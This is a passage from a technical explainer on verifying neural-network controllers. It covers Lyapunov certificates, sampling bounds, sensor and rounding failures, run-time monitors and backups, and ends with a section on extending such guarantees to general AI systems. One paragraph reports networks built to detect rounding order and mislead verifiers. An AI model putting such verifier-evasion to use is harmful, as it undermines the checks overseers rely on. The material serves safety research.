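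A Lyapunov function V can replace the step-by-step analysis. V must fall at every control step until the system reaches its target. Li and colleagues require V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where x' is the state one step after x and the positive number κ sets how fast V must fall. If this holds for every state in a region that the system never leaves, it holds at every step of every run. A verifier therefore has to analyse only one step, so errors can't build up over time.

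For the small loop and V = x², κ is 0.75, which also proves a deadline. From x = 2, V starts at 4 and is at most 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625 after three steps. That is below 0.09, so |x| is below 0.3, which meets the earlier STL requirement. In larger systems, deadlines obtained this way tend to be loose, because κ has to hold even where V falls most slowly.

α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped regions, and a system may leave a box through a corner even though V is falling. Li and colleagues therefore pick a level ρ and check that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts in the box with V below ρ then never leaves that set of states.

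The same scheme handles disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step. Li and colleagues show that the system stays in the set where V ≤ ρ if ν/κ ≤ ρ. For x' = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05 and V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and ν is 0.05. Then ν/κ is 0.1, so a run that starts with |x| ≤ 0.1 stays within that range.

Barrier certificates prove safety without requiring progress towards a target. They use the same kind of condition as BarrierNet. A function h, which is zero or positive in the safe set, may shrink at a rate of at most αh for some positive α. BarrierNet enforces its condition on each command during a run, whereas a verifier checks the condition for the whole safe set in advance. This version also assumes continuous control, so it doesn't directly cover sample-and-hold.

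With certificates, a long horizon no longer adds computation, but many variables still do. The check has to cover the whole region, which is often much larger than the start set, and branch and bound may still split it into exponentially many boxes. Near the target, V can fall only by amounts too small to confirm with loose bounds, so in continuous time verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target.

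Engineers also have to find a suitable function, and they often train it together with the controller. The training method affects how long the proof takes. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that a model trained with the verifier's bounds in the loss was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. If a candidate function fails the check, the system may still be safe, since another function might succeed.

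### Sets from samples

Simulation can also estimate reachable sets, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the number of variables. Suppose an engineer simulates N random runs and draws the smallest box around their states at a given time. A new run from the same distribution falls outside the box only if its value of some variable is larger or smaller than in all the other runs. With n variables, at most 2n of the N + 1 runs can meet this condition. Each run is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new run falls outside the box is at most 2n/(N + 1).

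For 12 variables, 2,399 runs bring the bound on this probability down to 1 per cent. If the run must stay inside a separate box at each of 50 points in time, the bound becomes 50 times as large, and the engineer needs 119,999 runs to bring it back to 1 per cent. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the form of the plant's equations, so the method works even with a full image simulator in the loop.

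The guarantee no longer covers every start. If all the boxes avoid an obstacle, a new run hits it at the times the boxes cover with probability at most 1 per cent, averaged over the random draws. The runs outside the boxes are the extreme ones, which may well be the dangerous ones. Like the conformal bounds on STL scores, this bound also relies on real runs following the same distribution as the simulated ones.

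### Which limits are proved

Exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method can settle every case. The same limit applies to a fixed number of control steps with a linear plant, because unrolling the loop turns it into one larger ReLU network. A fast method can still be sound if it sometimes returns "unknown", as a single pass of linear bounds does. NP-completeness doesn't show that trained controllers are hard to verify, since the hard cases in the proof encode logic puzzles.

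When time is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ever reaches a target. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this using simple programs with two counters. Each line of such a program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

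The proof uses a ReLU network that carries out one line of the program. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their next values. The plant makes the network's output the next state. The loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the program stops, so a method that could decide reachability for all loops could also decide, for every program, whether it stops. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough.

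For some plants, including those that switch between several linear equations, a method that computes the reachable states step by step will eventually find the target if the loop can reach it. If the loop can't, the method may run forever. With unsafe states as the target, it would eventually find any violation but could not confirm that every safe loop is safe. Individual loops can still be proved safe for unlimited time, as the taxiing aircraft shows.

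No comparable theorem shows that the other difficulties are unavoidable. The number kⁿ applies to a uniform grid, and a method that needs fewer cuts would avoid it. How fast the error grows over the horizon depends on the shapes a tool uses and on how much of the relation between state and command it keeps. Both have improved, and no proof rules out further improvement for the controllers engineers train in practice. The camera problem is different because even an instant verifier would need a description of the images the real camera can produce.

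## What can go wrong after a proof, and what can be checked while the controller runs?

A proof about a control system applies only to a model of it. The real system can still fail if its timing, plant, disturbances or sensors differ from the model, if the computer rounds numbers that are exact in the proof, or if the specification doesn't match what the engineers intended. Engineers can detect some of these problems by checking the system while it runs, in time to hand control to a backup.

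### Timing, plant and disturbances

The competition pendulum from the first section meets its requirement under sample-and-hold, where the controller issues a new command every 0.05 s, but fails it under continuous feedback with the same network weights. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second, and its angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it meets the requirement under sample-and-hold. Sasaki and colleagues report a run under continuous feedback that starts at the largest angle and velocity and is still outside the required range at 0.5 s.

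Slower feedback can also succeed where faster feedback fails in the small loop. From x = 2, as computed earlier, the loop reaches 1 after one second under sample-and-hold but only 1.21 under continuous feedback, because the continuously updated command weakens as x falls. A requirement of x ≤ 1.1 after one second therefore holds only under sample-and-hold. The pendulum probably arrives late for the same reason.

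A real controller matches neither model exactly. Its computer takes time to calculate each command, and the intervals between samples vary slightly. A proof that assumes intervals of exactly 0.05 s doesn't cover an interval of 0.06 s. To cover it, the analysis has to treat the interval as uncertain, which makes the computed reachable sets larger.

Small changes to the plant's equations can also reverse a verification result, as they did for the pendulum and two of the cart's controllers when Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER in discrete time.

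Proofs also differ in which disturbances they cover. In the competition's simple-car problem, an unknown error of up to 0.0001 acts on the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers model it as an unknown constant, so their proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run. A changing error can push the state further than a constant one. For example, suppose x starts at zero and each step replaces it with −0.5x + w, where w is between −0.05 and 0.05. A constant w never moves x further than 0.05 from zero, but a w that changes sign at every step can push it almost 0.1 away.

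### Sensors

Most of the proofs described so far assume the controller receives the exact state. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on a small model racing car with a real sensor. The car steered through a hallway using lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays. The networks used 21 rays and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each.

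The property to prove was that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, from any start in a range 20 cm wide. Verisig needed strips of 0.2 to 0.5 cm to prove it, and each strip took between one and two and a half hours on average. It verified seven of the twelve controllers. Ivanov and colleagues then drove each controller ten times with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. Adding up their results gives:

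| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

When a lidar ray hits a reflective surface, the lidar may report open space where there is a wall. The proof for one controller used a sensor model that did not include such faults, and the controller was safe in nine runs with the reflective surfaces covered and in none with them uncovered. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) proposes a way to model these faults so that a verifier can account for them.

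Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the lidar model is accurate. Their data support a weaker claim. The unverified controllers did just as well in the covered hallway, so an unfinished proof doesn't mean a controller is unsafe. The training algorithm made a much larger difference in the uncovered hallway, where controllers trained with DDPG were safe in 22 of 60 runs and those trained with TD3, a later version of DDPG, were safe in 54 of 60.

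A proof can account for sensor errors if engineers can bound them. Lin and colleagues treat the error in the state estimate as adversarial, so it may take any value within its bounds at every moment. They combine the sensor, the estimator and the controller into one system and apply Hamilton-Jacobi analysis to it.

Their main example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set error bounds that contain a chosen share of them. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting state with bounds that contain 99.68 per cent of the errors, but when they widened the bounds to contain 99.7 per cent, the worst permitted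 errors could steer it off the runway. Each analysis took at most 2 s on a graphics processor, so they could try other steering gains, and found some that remain safe at 99.7 per cent.

The 99.68 per cent is the share of images within the bounds, not the probability that the aircraft stays safe. If the camera took ten images a second and errors were independent, a 20-second run would contain 0.6 images outside the bounds on average. One such image is unlikely to cause an accident, since the failures require errors that keep pushing the aircraft the wrong way. But real cameras may also make errors that never appear in simulated images.

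The second example is a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images in the dark. The bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m per second until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Bounding the commands of the rover's neural network with α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes, and the Hamilton-Jacobi computation took another 20 s. Lin and colleagues also tried random sampling on a controller without a network. It missed many unsafe starting states, even with 10,000 runs from each point of their grid, because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for several seconds, the way an adversary's errors do.

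### Rounding

Verifiers usually describe a network with real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to refute a verifier's results. The verifier had reported that small changes to certain inputs could not alter a trained network's output, but they found changes that did. Some verifiers try to avoid such errors by rounding their bounds outwards, which ensures that the bounds contain the exact real-valued output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the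 deployed network produces a rounded output. They misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly.

Those networks were designed to deceive, and an engineer who trains a controller is unlikely to produce one by accident. For ordinary controllers, the effect of rounding depends on whether the loop shrinks or amplifies errors. If each step of the small loop adds a rounding error of up to one millionth, the total error never exceeds two millionths, because the loop halves earlier errors at each step. In a loop that multiplies errors by 1.5 at each step, the same rounding could add up to an error of about 1,300 after 50 steps.

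A proof can cover rounding either by verifying the program that actually runs, usually written in C, or by treating rounding as a disturbance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the standard file formats for networks don't contain enough detail for the first method. For the second, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, model the loop as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other disturbs the sensors, the actuators and the computation. A winning strategy for the first player is a safe controller, even with limited precision.

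### A specification that says something else

A verifier checks the formula it receives, even if the formula is wrong. Researchers often say that people can read temporal logic and spot such mistakes. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed this kind of readability, but none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 situations from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team. For each situation, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plans lose, or no because no plan can satisfy the specification.

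On average, people were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for uniform guessing. They tended to approve specifications, so more often than not they were right about valid ones and wrong about ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Approving a faulty specification is the more dangerous error, because a verifier would then prove that a controller satisfies a faulty requirement. People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, and translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

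Experts also make mistakes. Meng and Fan's printed formula for "always avoid obstacles" in their ship tasks requires the ship's distance from the obstacle's centre to be at most the obstacle's radius, which would keep the ship inside the obstacle. This is probably a misprint, since their ships did avoid obstacles in the tests. The competition report gives the climb rate for pilots as "1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound and presumably means feet per minute. It also lists immrax's result for attitude control as "falsified" in a table but as verified in the text. Sasaki and colleagues note that the specifications are currently kept in a plain text file and suggest a standard format.

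Language models can write the formulas, but they also make mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026) presents a system that translates English requirements into STL, and the paper lists typical errors. Some commercial models read a verb of motion as a "rise" event, which requires a condition to change from false to true. A tank that is full from the start would satisfy "the level is at least 2 m" but not "the level rises to 2 m". *ReasonSTL*'s own system sometimes moves an if-then statement outside the "always" that should contain it. The formula for "whenever the distance is too small, restore it within 2 s" may then apply only at the first moment of the run.

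### Monitoring a run before it ends

An STL monitor computes the score of a run during the run. Later states are unknown, so the monitor keeps an interval of possible scores. Take the earlier requirement "eventually within 3 steps |x| is at most 0.3, and always x is at most 2.5", and suppose the first two states are 2 and 1. The best margin so far for the "eventually" part is −0.7, and no later state can give more than 0.3. A later state could also exceed the limit of 2.5 by any amount. The score therefore lies between minus infinity and 0.3, so the run could still satisfy or violate the requirement.

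If the next state is 2.6, the upper end drops to −0.1 and the monitor reports a violation that has already happened. To warn earlier, the monitor has to predict the rest of the run.

Such a prediction becomes sound when it uses reachable sets. Suppose a disturbance of up to ±0.05 acts on the small loop. From x = 1, the next state lies in [0.45, 0.55] and the one after that in [0.175, 0.325]. These sets give an interval of [−0.025, 0.125] for the whole score. The interval includes negative values, so the monitor can warn two steps before the deadline that the run may narrowly miss its goal. Interval STL, described earlier, is fast enough for this. In Baird and colleagues' simulation, computing the interval took 1.4 ms.

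If no reliable model exists, conformal prediction can use recorded runs to bound the forecast's error with a chosen probability. For example, if the predicted score is 0.05 and the error bound is 0.08, the monitor can guarantee only a score of at least −0.03 at that probability, so it should raise an alarm.

A monitor that repeatedly evaluates a formula must also shift the formula's time windows. Meng and Fan give the example "always between 5 and 10 steps from now, stay at A". One step later, the window should be 4 to 9 steps from now. If the monitor keeps evaluating the original formula, the deadline for reaching A moves one step later each time, and the robot may never go there. They solve this by adding a timer to the state and writing the requirement using the timer's value.

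### Checking a command before sending it

Instead of only raising an alarm, a run-time check can block a dangerous command. At each control step, the computer does the following:

1. It encloses the possible true states in a set, using the measurement and a bound on its error.
2. It runs the network to get a proposed command.
3. It encloses every state that the plant can pass through until the next sample under this command and any permitted disturbance.
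4. It sends the command if this enclosure avoids the unsafe states and ends inside a set from which a backup controller is known to be safe. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

The network in step 2 can be any size, because its command is already known and the check has to analyse only the plant. A controller far too large to verify in advance can therefore still run with such a check.

The unstable plant from the section on working backwards, dx/dt = x + u, shows how the check works. Commands range from −1 to 1, and x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The backup is the constant command −1, which keeps the state at or below 1 if it starts there. Suppose the state is 0.9 and the network can choose a new command every 0.1 s. The check accepts the command 0, which leads to 0.995, and rejects the command 0.5, which leads to 1.047. If the measurement could be off by 0.02, the true state could be 0.92, and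 even the command 0 could lead to 1.017. The check would then reject that command too, so less accurate sensors make the backup intervene more often.

A check that looks several steps ahead can intervene less abruptly, but it must also bound the network's future commands and finish before the next command is due. The competition's times give a rough idea of what is feasible. The table shows the fastest time of any sample-and-hold tool divided by the number of control periods it covered.

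| Problem | Time between commands | Analysis time per control period |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, tanh controller | 0.5 s | 0.01 s |
| Single pendulum | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 0.2 s | 0.08 s |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | 0.11 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 0.67 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 0.05 s | 3.4 s |

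At this rate, a run-time check could cover about ten periods ahead for the cruise controller and less than one period for the quadrotor. These times come from a 64-core server, and the check would run slower on most vehicles' computers. But it would also have less to compute, because it starts from one measured state and its error, whereas the tools had to cover the entire start set and often split it into many parts. Both effects are hard to estimate without a test on the actual hardware.

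### Why the backup needs its own guarantee

In the example, a check that covered only the next second would have accepted the command 0.5, because it leads to 1.047, which is still far from 2. But above 1, even the strongest command can't stop the state from rising. From 1.047, the system reaches 2 after about three seconds under the command −1, and sooner under any other command. By the time the check detects the danger, the backup can no longer keep the state from reaching 2.

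The backup therefore needs a proof that it keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over, either for unlimited time or until the system has stopped safely. The proof must allow for the same disturbances and sensor errors as the check. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer show one way to prove safety for unlimited time. They reuse results from control theory that describe an envelope of safe commands for each state. If a logical proof shows that any controller that stays within this envelope is safe forever, a network verifier only has to check that the network's commands stay within it. The same envelope can also be used as the condition in a run-time check.

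The lunar rover's backup with such a guarantee is to turn on its headlights. Lin and colleagues first computed the states from which the rover is unsafe even with the lights on. For every other state, they then computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before its growing error could carry it into one of these unsafe states. The rover switches its lights on before that time runs out. In simulation, it stayed safe when started from states that had led to collisions in the dark. The lights came on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the controller it had learned to imitate, because the network tolerated less error.

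Meng and Fan's backup has a weaker guarantee. Their system monitors the network's predicted trajectory, and if this violates the formula, the backup tries a grid of possible commands for the first step, then for the first two steps, and so on. It picks the sequence with the highest score. If none satisfies the whole formula, it looks for one that at least satisfies the safety conditions. They tested it on a simulated ship, with one obstacle larger and another in a different place than in training:

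| | Safe | Satisfied the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6% | 54% |
| Network with backup | 100% | 85% |

The combined system was slower than the network alone, but still three times as fast as methods that plan from scratch at every step.

The result is impressive, but the theorem behind the backup only gives a lower bound on the probability that the search finds a solution when one exists. For example, suppose a single command ranges from −1 to 1, the search tries 12 values per step, and a good sequence tolerates errors of 0.05. The theorem then guarantees a 50 per cent chance of success for one step and 0.1 per cent for ten. The backup is therefore not verified, although its actual chance of success may be much higher, as the ship test suggests.

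A backup can also make matters worse by taking over too often, as the always-active filter did in the earlier pursuit problem. Engineers should therefore report both how often the backup intervenes and how often the system fails.

A backup also doesn't help if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the network. When the racing car's lidar readings show open space instead of a wall, a run-time check that uses them will also classify the path as clear. The check needs a second source of information, or an error bound wide enough to include missing walls.

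### Extending the guarantees to general AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and others propose similar guarantees for AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a neural network controller, the world model is the plant's equations, the specification is the STL formula, and the verifier is the reachability tool. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

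One objection is that nobody has a world model for most of what a general AI system does. Modeling a car in a hallway takes only four state variables and a map of the walls, and the proof still failed in practice because the model left out reflections. A system that writes software or advises people affects computers, markets and human decisions, none of which have reliable equations. A certificate based on a wrong model could also create false confidence.

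Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of outcomes, as a disturbance set does, without predicting everything. The guarantee then holds for every outcome in the range. Lin and colleagues dealt with camera errors this way. But the range has to contain what really happens, and a wider range makes the proof harder. For the taxiing aircraft, the guarantee failed when the bounds were widened to cover 99.7 per cent of observed errors instead of 99.68 per cent. For an open-ended task, a range wide enough to be credible might rule out every useful action.

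A second objection is that some requirements, such as "do no harm", are hard to write as formulas, unlike "stay 0.3 m from the wall". One reply is to specify only particular harms in a limited task, such as overloading a power line, and leave the rest to other safeguards. Another is to let AI systems draft the specifications and have people review them. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people approved faulty specifications more often than they caught them, even for a simple game, which is evidence against relying on such review. Better training and tools might help, but Siu and colleagues recommend testing them before claiming that they work.

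Run-time checks partly address the first objection. If the world stops behaving as the model predicts, a monitor can detect this and switch to a backup. This works well when a safe backup exists, as it does for a rover that can turn on its lights. The backup is less clear for an AI system that has already sent a message or changed a database, because stopping doesn't undo those actions.

So far, the examples come mostly from control. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars announced a talk in February 2026, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2026), in which Samuel Teuber presents the envelope method described above. That method works because physicists and engineers have already established how the plant behaves and which commands are safe. A general AI system would need comparable knowledge about every part of the world it can affect, or strict limits on what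 it can affect.
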